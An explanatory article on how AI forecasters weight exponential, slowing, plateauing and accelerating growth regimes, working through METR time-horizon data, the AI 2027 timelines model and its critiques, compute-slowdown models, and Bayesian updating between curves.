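# Weighting continued growth, slowdown, plateau and acceleration in AI forecasts

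## What it means to mix growth regimes in a forecast

People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often start with a measure that has grown for years and estimate when it will reach a given level. The date depends on whether growth continues at its past rate, slows down, stops at a ceiling or speeds up. Many forecasters assume one of these paths and extrapolate along it. Others give each path a probability, work out the dates it implies, and combine the results into one distribution, weighted by those probabilities.

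METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a chart of the length of software task that AI models can handle. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) fitted four curves to the data behind the chart, which then ran up to the model GPT-5.2. All four matched the past about equally well, so forecasters who agree on the data can still expect different curves to hold. Their choice changes the date when AI is forecast to succeed half the time at software tasks that would take a skilled person a month. Continuing the exponential trend gives September 2028, while the two accelerating curves give November 2027 and January 2028. The levelling-off curve gives practically no date, because it almost never reaches month-long tasks.

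### Regimes, weights and mixtures

A growth regime is a way a trend may continue: exponential, slowing, saturating (levelling off at a ceiling) or accelerating. A forecaster gives each regime a probability, called its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The forecaster then multiplies each regime's probability distribution by its weight and adds the results to get a single distribution, called a mixture.

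For a single date the sum is short. Suppose that a forecaster in early 2026 wanted the chance that AI would reach month-long tasks by the end of June 2028:

| Regime | Weight | Chance by June 2028 if this regime holds | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth continues | 0.50 | 20% | 10% |
| Growth accelerates | 0.30 | 90% | 27% |
| Growth levels off too early | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |

The total is 37%. The chances in the third column are rough readings of the ranges Moss reports, and the weights are invented. Repeating the sum for every date gives the whole distribution. In symbols, if T is the date of arrival and wᵢ the weight of regime i, then P(T ≤ t) = Σ wᵢ · P(T ≤ t | regime i).

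The forecaster sums probabilities rather than dates, because a regime that "almost never" reaches the threshold has no date to average. In this example, the levelling-off regime keeps its 20% however far ahead the forecast extends, so the chance of arrival never rises above 80%. The remaining 20% is the probability of never, meaning the chance that AI does not reach the threshold at any date.

A forecaster who uses a mixture expects one regime to turn out true but does not know which, so the mixture is not a compromise curve halfway between the others. It can have two humps with a dip between them, and its median can fall on a date that none of its regimes makes likely. Moss gives the example of a reader who believes in acceleration but has no preference between the two accelerating curves, and so puts 50% on each. This is already a mixture, though a narrow one, because it gives no weight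 to the trend continuing or to a plateau.

### How METR measures time horizon

METR's chart plots each AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure with a set of 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take people seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours.

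To time the tasks, the team had professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt most of them. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. For 21 tasks with no human attempts, the team used researchers' estimates.

The AI models then tried the same tasks, about eight times each. Models mostly succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so the team fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, an S-shaped curve along which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer:

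P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h and β are parameters fitted for each model, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the model's probability of success is 80%. With natural logarithms, it equals h divided by 4^(1/β), so the ratio between the two horizons depends only on how steeply the model's success falls off as tasks get longer.

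Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) converted this gap into a delay of about 14 months between AI succeeding at a task 50% of the time and succeeding 80% of the time.

The time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long an AI works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI with a two-hour horizon can also succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on around a third,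 and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues then plotted the horizons against the models' release dates. On a logarithmic scale the points lay close to a straight line, as they would under exponential growth. From 2019 to early 2025, the doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes, which is nearly twelve doublings longer.

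The same arithmetic gives a date for month-long tasks. The team counts a month as 167 working hours, which is 91 times o3's horizon, or six and a half more doublings. At 207 days each, these doublings take about 3.7 years and end around the close of 2028. The team's central estimate was somewhat later, in mid-2029, because o3 lay above the long-run trend line. The team also noticed that growth since 2024 looked faster, and that at that pace month-long tasks could come in 2027 or even late 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that growth has stayed fast, with a horizon of about a working week in November 2026 and a doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures already make Moss's September 2028 date look late for a trend that merely continues.

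### A regime belongs to a measure

Whether growth counts as exponential or accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If an AI's skill rose at a constant rate, its horizon would grow quickly through the flat range and then more slowly.

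Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doubts that many month-long software tasks are really single tasks, since people usually break such projects into pieces and share them out. If AI agents could divide work this way perfectly, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, and the measured time horizon would rise sharply for reasons that have little to do with faster progress. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work but may go surprisingly far.

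Forecasters also use the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one score for each model. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses milestones. One, from April 2025, is the superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best programmers, much faster and cheaply. Another, the automated coder, has no speed or cost requirement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

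Forecasting a date for the automated coder from time horizons takes two judgments. The first is how long a time horizon is enough. Kokotajlo lowered his median requirement from three years to one year, at 80% success, after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. The second is the growth regime, or how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. According to a January 2026 note for METR, this assumption alone can move the date anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

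### Status-quo anchoring and naive extrapolation

Mixing regimes is meant to protect a forecaster from two errors. One is status-quo anchoring, which means starting from the present and predicting too little change. For example, someone who hears that AI can do five-hour tasks might guess eight hours for the end of the year, when the past trend alone would take it to nearly twenty.

Cotra's own forecast is a milder case. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra saw signs that the recent pace was faster and raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By early March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative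 and expected more than 100 hours by December. She had anchored on the old trend rather than the present level, but the effect was similar, because she had evidence of faster growth and adjusted only slightly for it.

Naive extrapolation is extending a past trend without allowing for the chance that it bends. A parent who extended the line between a child's heights at two and ten would predict a height of more than two and a half meters at thirty. The error can make a forecast of technological progress too slow as well as too fast, though people often treat it as a form of over-optimism. Kwa and colleagues used the words "naive extrapolation" for their own mid-2029 estimate, and the trend has since bent upward, so their date now looks too late.

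The more common complaint is that extrapolating trend lines predicts too much progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs in their own internal work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Most of that gap reflects the difference between benchmark tasks and messy real ones, which is a separate issue from a change in the growth rate. However, Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart would predict, which is relevant to the growth rate.

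The same forecaster can lean toward both errors within months. METR's November 2026 reading of about a working week is close to the top of Cotra's January range and well short of the 100 hours she expected in March, although METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime. A mixture is supposed to reduce both errors, because the weight on acceleration moves the forecast away from the present and the weight on a slowdown or plateau keeps it from extending the trend too far.

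### Error bars and scenarios

A mixture and a single trend with error bars both produce a range of dates, but the width of the range comes from different kinds of uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues repeated their extrapolation 10,000 times for each source of noise, varying, for instance, which tasks, runs and models went into the fit, and got an 80% interval about two years wide. Every repetition continued an exponential trend, so the interval covers uncertainty about how steep the trend is but not about whether it stays exponential. They attribute most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to differences between their tasks and real work, neither of which the interval includes.

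In Moss's figures, the 95% range for the exponential curve runs from March 2028 to May 2029, but the central dates of both accelerating curves fall before that range. Better measurements of past models could narrow the range, and a forecaster who looked only at it would then feel more certain without being better protected against a change of regime.

A set of scenarios, by contrast, describes several regimes without saying how likely each is, and many scenario reports leave this out on purpose. Kwa and colleagues do something similar when they give one date for the long-run trend and an earlier one for the trend since 2024. They say they have little confidence in the faster trend, which rests on only seven models, but they don't give it a probability. A reader who needs to know the chance of month-long tasks by a certain year can't calculate it from the two dates. Weights would let the reader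 calculate that chance and would let anyone score the forecast afterwards. If someone published the 37% for June 2028, for example, it could be scored that July.

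## The curves: continuing, slowing, levelling off and accelerating

To work out the chance of arrival under each regime, a forecaster needs a curve for that regime. The simplest way to draw one is to count doublings, as in the earlier calculation for month-long tasks. Reaching a threshold H from the current horizon H₀ requires n = log₂(H/H₀) doublings under every regime, but the regimes differ in how long those doublings take.

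### Doublings that keep, gain or lose length

Let the first doubling take a time D, and let each later doubling take d times as long as the one before. The doublings then last D, Dd, Dd² and so on, and n of them add up to

time for n doublings = D · (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

The number d is the doubling factor. When d is 1, all doublings are equally long, growth is exponential and the total time is nD. When d is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and growth is subexponential. When d is below 1, each doubling is shorter than the last and growth is superexponential. In this case dⁿ shrinks toward zero as n rises, so the total time cannot exceed D/(1 − d), however many doublings the threshold requires.

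Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used this formula in the research behind AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario. They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their median doubling time was 4.5 months, a compromise between the long-run trend of seven months and the faster pace since 2024. For acceleration, they assumed each doubling would take 10% less time than the last (d = 0.9), and for a slowdown, 10% more (d = 1.1).

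The two forecasters disagreed widely about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of work and Lifland's was ten years. Lifland thought that six months would be enough on real work, timed by the best programmers, but he raised the figure because METR's tasks leave out difficulties of real projects, such as poor feedback, and because the people who timed them were not the very best. At 2,000 working hours a year, ten years is 20,000 hours. The top of his 80% range was 1,200 years. The formula gives these crossing times:

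| Threshold at 80% success | Doublings from 15 minutes | Accelerating (d = 0.9) | Exponential (d = 1) | Slowing (d = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (one month) | 9.4 | 28 months | 42 months | 65 months |
| 20,000 hours (ten years) | 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months | 168 months |
| 2.4 million hours (1,200 years) | 23.2 | 41 months | 104 months | 365 months |

Counted from March 2025, Lifland's ten-year threshold falls in spring 2028 if growth accelerates, spring 2031 if it continues and early 2039 if it slows. The slowing curve takes a little over twice as long as the accelerating one to reach month-long tasks, and about nine times as long to reach 1,200-year tasks. The curves are hard to tell apart early on. In November 2026, twenty months in, they give 80% horizons of about 12, 5.4 and 3.6 hours, a spread of roughly a factor of three, whereas METR's confidence interval for Claude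 Opus 4.6 alone spans a factor of twelve.

Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at time t:

H(t) = H₀ · (1 − (1 − d) · t/D)^(ln 2 / ln d)

With d = 1.1 and D = 4.5 months, this becomes H₀ · (1 + t/45)^7.3, with t in months. The horizon grows roughly as the seventh power of time, which is slower than any exponential in the long run but has no upper limit. The "subexponential" curve therefore reaches every threshold eventually, so the model behind AI 2027 includes a slowdown but no plateau. Lifland put 10% weight on this curve and 45% on each of the other two. The 10% adds late arrival dates to the forecast, but no probability that a threshold is never reached.

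### Levelling off

A plateau needs a different formula. The usual choice is the logistic curve, which has a ceiling K:

H(t) = K / (1 + (K/H₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/D))

While the horizon is far below K, this is almost exactly exponential growth with doubling time D. When the horizon reaches half of K, its growth rate has halved, and growth keeps slowing as the horizon approaches the ceiling K without reaching it.

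The effect of the ceiling, K, depends on where it lies relative to the threshold. With the same 15-minute start and 4.5-month doubling time, and a ceiling of 1,000 hours, the horizon takes 43 months to reach one month, which is one month longer than on the exponential curve. With a ceiling of 200 hours it takes 54 months, and with a ceiling of 100 hours it never gets there. A forecaster who gives weight to saturation has to say where the ceiling might be, since a high one hardly changes the forecast for month-long tasks.

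Past data are little help with this. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) drew six possible continuations of METR's data. One was a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10 hours, a figure titotal called arbitrary. With the settings above, a 10-hour ceiling would give a horizon of 84 minutes after one year, against 95 minutes for the exponential curve, and no existing measurement could reliably tell the two apart.

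Lifland and Jurkovic had the same problem in another part of their forecast, where they fitted a logistic curve to AI scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. They set the ceiling by judgment at a score of about 2.0, and thought the best human would get about 1.5. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fitted curve had already nearly reached its maximum. titotal didn't believe this result and offered it as a sign that such fits can't locate a ceiling before growth has clearly passed its midpoint. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defended the use of judgment because METR had estimated the highest achievable scores and people had already attempted the tasks. That defense is fair for a benchmark with a known scoring scale, but nobody has a comparable reference point for the highest possible time horizon.

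### A ceiling in hours and a ceiling in ability

"Progress levels off" can mean that the horizon stops rising or that the AI's underlying ability stops improving, and one can happen without the other. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025) treats a long task as a sequence of steps, each with its own chance of failure. In the simplest version, every step is equally risky and one failed step ruins the task. An AI that fails 1% of steps would therefore complete 22-step tasks 80% of the time. At the same success rate, the task length rises to 223 steps if the AI fails 0.1% of steps, and to about 2,230 if it fails 0.01%.

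Reliability per step can't exceed 100%, so its curve would flatten as it rose from 99% to 99.9% and then 99.99%, while the horizon would grow a hundredfold. If the failure rate instead got stuck at 0.1%, the horizon would stop at 223 steps, even if the AI kept learning new facts and working faster. Real agents can often notice and repair their mistakes, so their horizon depends less strictly on reliability per step than this arithmetic implies, but it can still grow rapidly while a measure of ability flattens.

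The AI Futures Project expects METR's time horizon to become infinite, even though it expects general measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index to stop rising at the limits of intelligence. The two expectations are compatible because METR measures the length of tasks by how long people take to do them. An AI has an infinite 80% horizon if it succeeds at least 80% of the time at every length of task that people can complete. To do that, it must outdo people, but it doesn't have to be able to do everything.

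In one argument, the group imagines human programmers working 100 times faster. If an ordinary attempt at a very long task has only a 2% chance of success, a programmer who can fit in 100 independent attempts and recognize a success has an 87% chance of finishing it. By this reasoning, an AI far faster than people would have a success rate above 80% on tasks of any length. The group allows that the rate might fall below 80% on extraordinarily long tasks, which would make the horizon finite but enormous.

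titotal found the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable, because it seems to call for a task that a person could finish only with infinite time. The group replied that this confuses human working time with the intrinsic difficulty of a task, and some tasks will indeed stay out of reach of any AI. The disagreement affects what a weight on saturation means. If ability levels off below that of skilled people, the horizon levels off too. If it levels off above, the horizon may pass every threshold first, and a forecaster who had put 20% on a plateau in ability would be wrong to carry all of it over to the probability of never. A measured plateau could also have a duller cause. When the group wrote its reply, METR's longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and a test can't follow a horizon much beyond its longest tasks.

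### The curve that reaches infinity

titotal's main mathematical objection concerns the limit D/(1 − d). With D = 4.5 months and d = 0.9 it is 45 months, so a curve that starts in March 2025 goes to infinity in December 2028. After that the formula stops making sense. titotal entered the year 2030 and got a complex number.

The date at which the accelerating curve reaches infinity depends on neither the starting horizon nor the threshold. According to titotal, a Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds almost 36 doublings. The most likely arrival date stayed in mid-2026, while the median moved to 2035. The two behaved so differently because, under the formula, the extra doublings add more than 13 years on the exponential curve but delay the ten-year threshold by only about eight months on the accelerating curve,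 from 37 months to 45.

titotal accepted that a formula that eventually breaks down can still be a useful approximation over a short period. But "faster than exponential" describes infinitely many curves, and titotal wanted a reason for choosing this one. As a comparison, titotal fitted another accelerating curve to METR's data, also with three adjustable numbers. The two were nearly indistinguishable over the past. In 2030 the AI 2027 type of curve gave an infinite horizon and the alternative gave a few months.

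The AI Futures Project replied that the nanosecond test lowers the starting horizon but should also lengthen the starting doubling time. In its view, the doubling time depends on how capable the AI already is, because long tasks draw on general skills such as planning, splitting up work and noticing errors. An AI that has these skills for one-year tasks needs little more for two-year tasks, whereas short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge. If the doubling time is 4.5 months at a 15-minute horizon, it must therefore be longer at a lower horizon, and the whole curve should move to the right. With d = 0.9, an AI at 15 nanoseconds would start with a doubling time of about 16 years and take about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

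This answers the nanosecond example but not the other half of the objection. Given today's horizon and doubling time, the curve still passes every threshold within 45 months, whether the threshold is ten years or a trillion years. A forecaster who expects infinite horizons can accept that. The timing then depends heavily on d, for which there is little evidence. The limit is 90 months if d is 0.95 and 30 months if d is 0.85.

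In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic had fixed d at 0.9 with no uncertainty. For the reply, Lifland estimated how hard doublings are at different horizons without first checking what his answers implied for the curve. Comparing hours with weeks gave a d of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. His intuitive estimates implied a curve that bends gently at first and sharply later, which a single d cannot produce. The group tried other formulas, found none that was better and just as simple, and kept the single-d formula with a median d of 0.92.

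Lifland had already tried a different remedy in May 2025, letting the horizon grow exponentially at first and superexponentially later. If each doubling takes 4.5 months up to a one-month horizon and only then do doubling times begin to shrink by 10% each, reaching the ten-year threshold takes about 65 months, much closer to the 73 months of pure exponential growth than to the 37 months of immediate acceleration. titotal thought the delay made the curve harder to justify, since the apparent speed-up in past data could no longer support it. Lifland chose the delay for a conceptual reason, because he expected substantial acceleration to begin at horizons of weeks to months, where planning and error correction start to dominate the work.

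### Slower growth of compute

So far time has been measured in calendar months, but the AI Futures Project's models apply d to "effective compute", the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Each doubling of the horizon requires a certain amount of growth in effective compute, and the number of months it takes depends on how fast effective compute is growing. If that growth speeds up or slows down, the trend can bend in calendar time even when d is 1, and a forecaster can model the change in growth directly.

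One possible cause is that compute grows more slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that this might happen because larger investments depend on things that take longer to build. A company that spends less than $30 million can rent chips almost immediately. Building a data center for $3 billion takes one to two years, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory, at around $300 billion, takes four to five.

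Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to time horizons. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. F can be any smooth function. In the second equation, more experiments speed up research, but because β is positive, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A soon settles at λ/β times that rate. Compute therefore contributes to the time horizon through both larger training runs and better algorithms.

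From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, that is possible only if a given percentage increase in effective compute always produced the same percentage increase in the horizon. If this continues, the horizon's growth rate will be proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate would halve the horizon's.

Whitfill and colleagues then use OpenAI's projection of its spending, under which compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. This moves the projected date for month-long tasks at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the date is seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon lags behind the 50% one, so more of its growth falls in the slow period. For the same reason, a compute slowdown delays high thresholds more than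 low ones.

The authors checked the relation on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in compute. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute along nearly parallel straight lines over about four orders of magnitude. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, and they don't regard the evidence as decisive. When they allowed for the flattening, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. In the formula they used for this version, the logarithm of the horizon approaches a fixed value as compute grows, although that ceiling may lie far above any threshold of interest.

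The main version has no ceiling. A compute slowdown turns one exponential into another with a longer doubling time. Even if compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve as a power of time under the second equation, much like the subexponential curve with d = 1.1. Most of the plateaus that forecasters worry about would need some other cause.

The model's dates are outdated because they start from the seven-month doubling time, and the horizon has since been doubling about twice as fast. The model treats horizon growth as proportional to compute growth, so it can explain that speed-up only if compute growth also roughly doubled. Otherwise something outside the model, such as a new training method, must have contributed. The estimated delays are more useful than the dates, but they depend on the assumption that compute rather than researchers' labor limits progress. Adding human labor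 to the model changes little, as halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI labor could change much more, and the authors say their model would stop applying if AI began to drive software progress without needing more compute.

### AI that speeds up AI research

That possibility is the main modelled cause of an upward bend. Lifland and Jurkovic gave AI a progress multiplier, meaning the factor by which its help speeds up the improvement of algorithms. It started at about 1.1, and Lifland's median for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 8.5. In between, they meant the multiplier m to follow

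m(x) = 1 + (m₀ − 1) · ((m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1))^x

where m₀ and m₁ are its starting and final values and x is the fraction of the distance covered. They attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to compute, which the multiplier doesn't affect, so the overall speed is (m + 1)/2. It rises from 1.05 at the start to 4.75 at the end.

On the exponential curve, this shortens the time to reach Lifland's ten-year threshold from 73 months to about 48, ignoring smaller adjustments. The "exponential" curve in AI 2027 therefore accelerates in calendar time. titotal called the label misleading, and the AI Futures Project added a note that it describes growth before accounting for AI's help with research.

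titotal also found an error in this part by running the simulation backward. In 2022 the multiplier came out at about 0.6, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down, although Jurkovic's own estimate was that they had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. The code was interpolating m itself instead of m − 1. Halfway to the superhuman coder it gave a multiplier of 3.06 where the intended formula gives 1.87. On the exponential curve, this mistake turns the 48 months into about 38. In the full simulation, correcting it moved the median by about nine months.

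Another critic, Peter Johnson, suggested or inspired changes that Lifland made in May 2025. Together with some smaller changes, they moved Lifland's median for the superhuman coder, in the version of the model based on time horizons, from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change, which took better account of diminishing returns to software research, added 13 months. Making acceleration more likely at longer horizons and less likely at the start added five months, and including uncertainty about d added one. Correcting titotal's error as well moved the median to November 2029, and the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

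The AI Futures Project described a shift of this size as normal in a young field, but the shift was more than two years in a forecast that had put the event little more than two years away. Most of the shift came from the treatment of AI's help with research, and the curve that titotal objected to stayed in the model. The group also withdrew an argument for acceleration based on the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, since a shrinking delay would make true progress slower than it looks. It agreed, too, that a widely shared graph of the AI 2027 trajectory had not come from the model.

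The group's next model, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), separates the effects of slower growth of inputs, AI's help with research and the changing difficulty of doublings. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of these five years came from AI's help having less effect before that milestone, one from slower growth in compute and staff, one from counting the compute that experiments need, and the rest from updated estimates of other quantities. The choice of curve still mattered. With Kokotajlo's settings, replacing superexponential with exponential growth in the horizon delayed the automated coder from 2029 to 2034.

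In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group gave this disagreement over the curve as a reason to rely less on time horizons. It now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In the full model behind this forecast, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve, or S-curve. The curve's ceiling is above 100%, so AI reaches full automation at a definite date instead of approaching it forever. Although a logistic curve eventually levels off, the speed-up from AI accelerates as the share of tasks left to people shrinks toward zero.

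## What the data say about which regime holds

A forecaster who has given each regime a weight should revise the weights as measurements come in. For any two regimes, Bayes' rule gives the revision:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The odds are the ratio between the two weights, and the Bayes factor is how many times more probable the new data are under one regime than under the other. If a forecaster puts 80% on exponential growth and 20% on an S-curve, the odds are 4 to 1. Data that are twice as probable under the S-curve cut the odds to 2 to 1 and raise the S-curve's weight to 33%.

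### What one measurement is worth

By the time an exponential has reached a height E, an S-curve that began along the same path but has a ceiling K lies log₂(1 + E/K) doublings below it. Measurement error can hide that gap. If the error has a standard deviation of s doublings, the logarithm of the Bayes factor from a single reading averages gap²/2s² in favor of whichever curve is true, so a typical Bayes factor is e^(gap²/2s²). With an error of half a doubling, this gives:

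| Height of the exponential | Gap in doublings | Typical Bayes factor | A 20% weight on a true S-curve becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the ceiling | 0.14 | 1.04 | 21% |
| Half the ceiling | 0.58 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Equal to the ceiling (the S-curve is at its inflection) | 1.00 | 7.4 | 65% |
| Twice the ceiling | 1.58 | about 150 | 97% |

Early data therefore barely change the weights. A single reading favors the wrong curve 45% of the time at a tenth of the ceiling, and still does 16% of the time at the inflection. Collecting many early readings adds little. One reading per doubling, up to the point where the exponential is at half the ceiling, gives a combined factor of about 2.6, less than the next reading gives alone.

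These figures are optimistic for real data. A forecaster doesn't know the ceiling or the exact slope of the exponential in advance, and a slightly longer doubling time can account for part of the gap. All the AIs attempt the same tasks, so their errors aren't independent. The error can also be larger than half a doubling. In early 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes with an interval of 170 to 729, which corresponds to an error of about half a doubling, but the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of twelve, which corresponds to almost a full doubling. With an error that large, the typical factor at the inflection drops from 7.4 to about 1.8.

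### Four curves with nearly the same fit

Moss's reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, shows the problem in METR's own data. It treats tasks like exam questions, giving each AI an ability score and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. Difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of the time a human needs, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Moss then modelled ability over time in four ways: as a straight line (which means exponential growth in the time horizon), a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve.

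To compare them, Moss estimated how well each version would predict a result left out of the fit, and added up the logarithms of the probabilities. The totals differed by at most about six points, which Moss treats as a tie, and the four versions were almost equally well calibrated. This kind of test rewards a curve for filling gaps among past results, so it has little bearing on what happens beyond the last data point, where the curves part:

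| Path of ability | One month of work, 50% success | 125 years of work, 50% success | 95% range for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never | |

Moss links the 125-year threshold to the AI Futures Project's automated coder. The straight line and the quadratic give dates ten months apart for reaching one month of work, and more than two and a half years apart for reaching 125 years.

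Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the prior assumption, so the data did little to distinguish between possible dates. The power law was more informative. It can grow slower or faster than an exponential, and the fitted curve grew faster, so in this model at least the data did not support subexponential growth.

A METR researcher replied that the horizon data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that most of the alternatives would probably fit the early years badly. Moss refitted all the curves with the older models included. The scores then differed by at most about three points, and a kink appeared before Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve fit well.

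The two sides also disagreed about 80% horizons. Moss thinks METR overstates them roughly tenfold because unusually hard tasks pull the average success rate down. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's. This dispute has little effect on the choice of regime, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without bending it. Moss thinks it changes the dates by about a year at most.

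### An S-curve with its inflection in 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 9, 2026) makes the most direct case for a plateau. It fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and finds that the curve's inflection point had already passed, on June 6, 2025. Kwa and colleagues had dismissed the S-curve because their own fit put the inflection far in the future.

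Ge and colleagues accept that a curve fit can't settle the matter, so they also offer a mechanism. In their account, growth until about 2023 came from larger base models, meaning models before any training in step-by-step reasoning. That growth flattened as scaling became too expensive, and reasoning training, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, then kept the overall trend going. They write the horizon as

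h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

where b is base ability, r is reasoning ability, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and r is zero for models without reasoning. When both b and r are S-curves, the fit puts the inflection of base ability in November 2024 and that of reasoning in June 2026.

A theorem in the paper describes what such products do. It simplifies the model to k S-curves multiplied together, with evenly spaced inflections at times α, 2α and so on up to kα, where α is at least 2:

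f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Before time 0, the product of the S-curves grows like e^(kx). From then until the last inflection it is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), and afterwards it stays between a quarter of its maximum and its maximum. In the middle period the growth rate is about k − x/α, which falls steadily from k to zero as one component after another levels off. Growth from a series of overlapping S-curves can therefore look exponential for a while and still end, unless someone adds a new component.

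The growth rate never rises in this simplified form, so the theorem can't account for a trend that got faster in 2024. The fitted model allows for that acceleration because its reasoning factor equals 1 until reasoning models appear and then begins to grow.

The paper acknowledges that it tested its curves on the same data used to fit them, with more adjustable parameters than METR used. It also notes that it has not validated its assumption that base ability and reasoning multiply, and that it leaves out other sources of progress. It treats continued exponential growth as plausible too, and says the plateau depends on whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning occurs.

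### Squared error in minutes or in logarithms

The June 2025 inflection depends heavily on how the curve was fitted. Ge and colleagues chose the S-curve that minimizes squared error in the horizon measured in units of time, whereas METR minimizes squared error in the horizon's logarithm. A curve that is too high by a factor of two everywhere would miss GPT-2's 2-second horizon by 2 seconds and GPT-5.1 Codex Max's horizon of nearly three hours by nearly three hours. After squaring, the second miss counts about 27 million times as much as the first, though on a logarithmic scale the two are equal. A fit in units of time is therefore almost entirely a fit to the models released since late 2024, whose horizons rose almost linearly.

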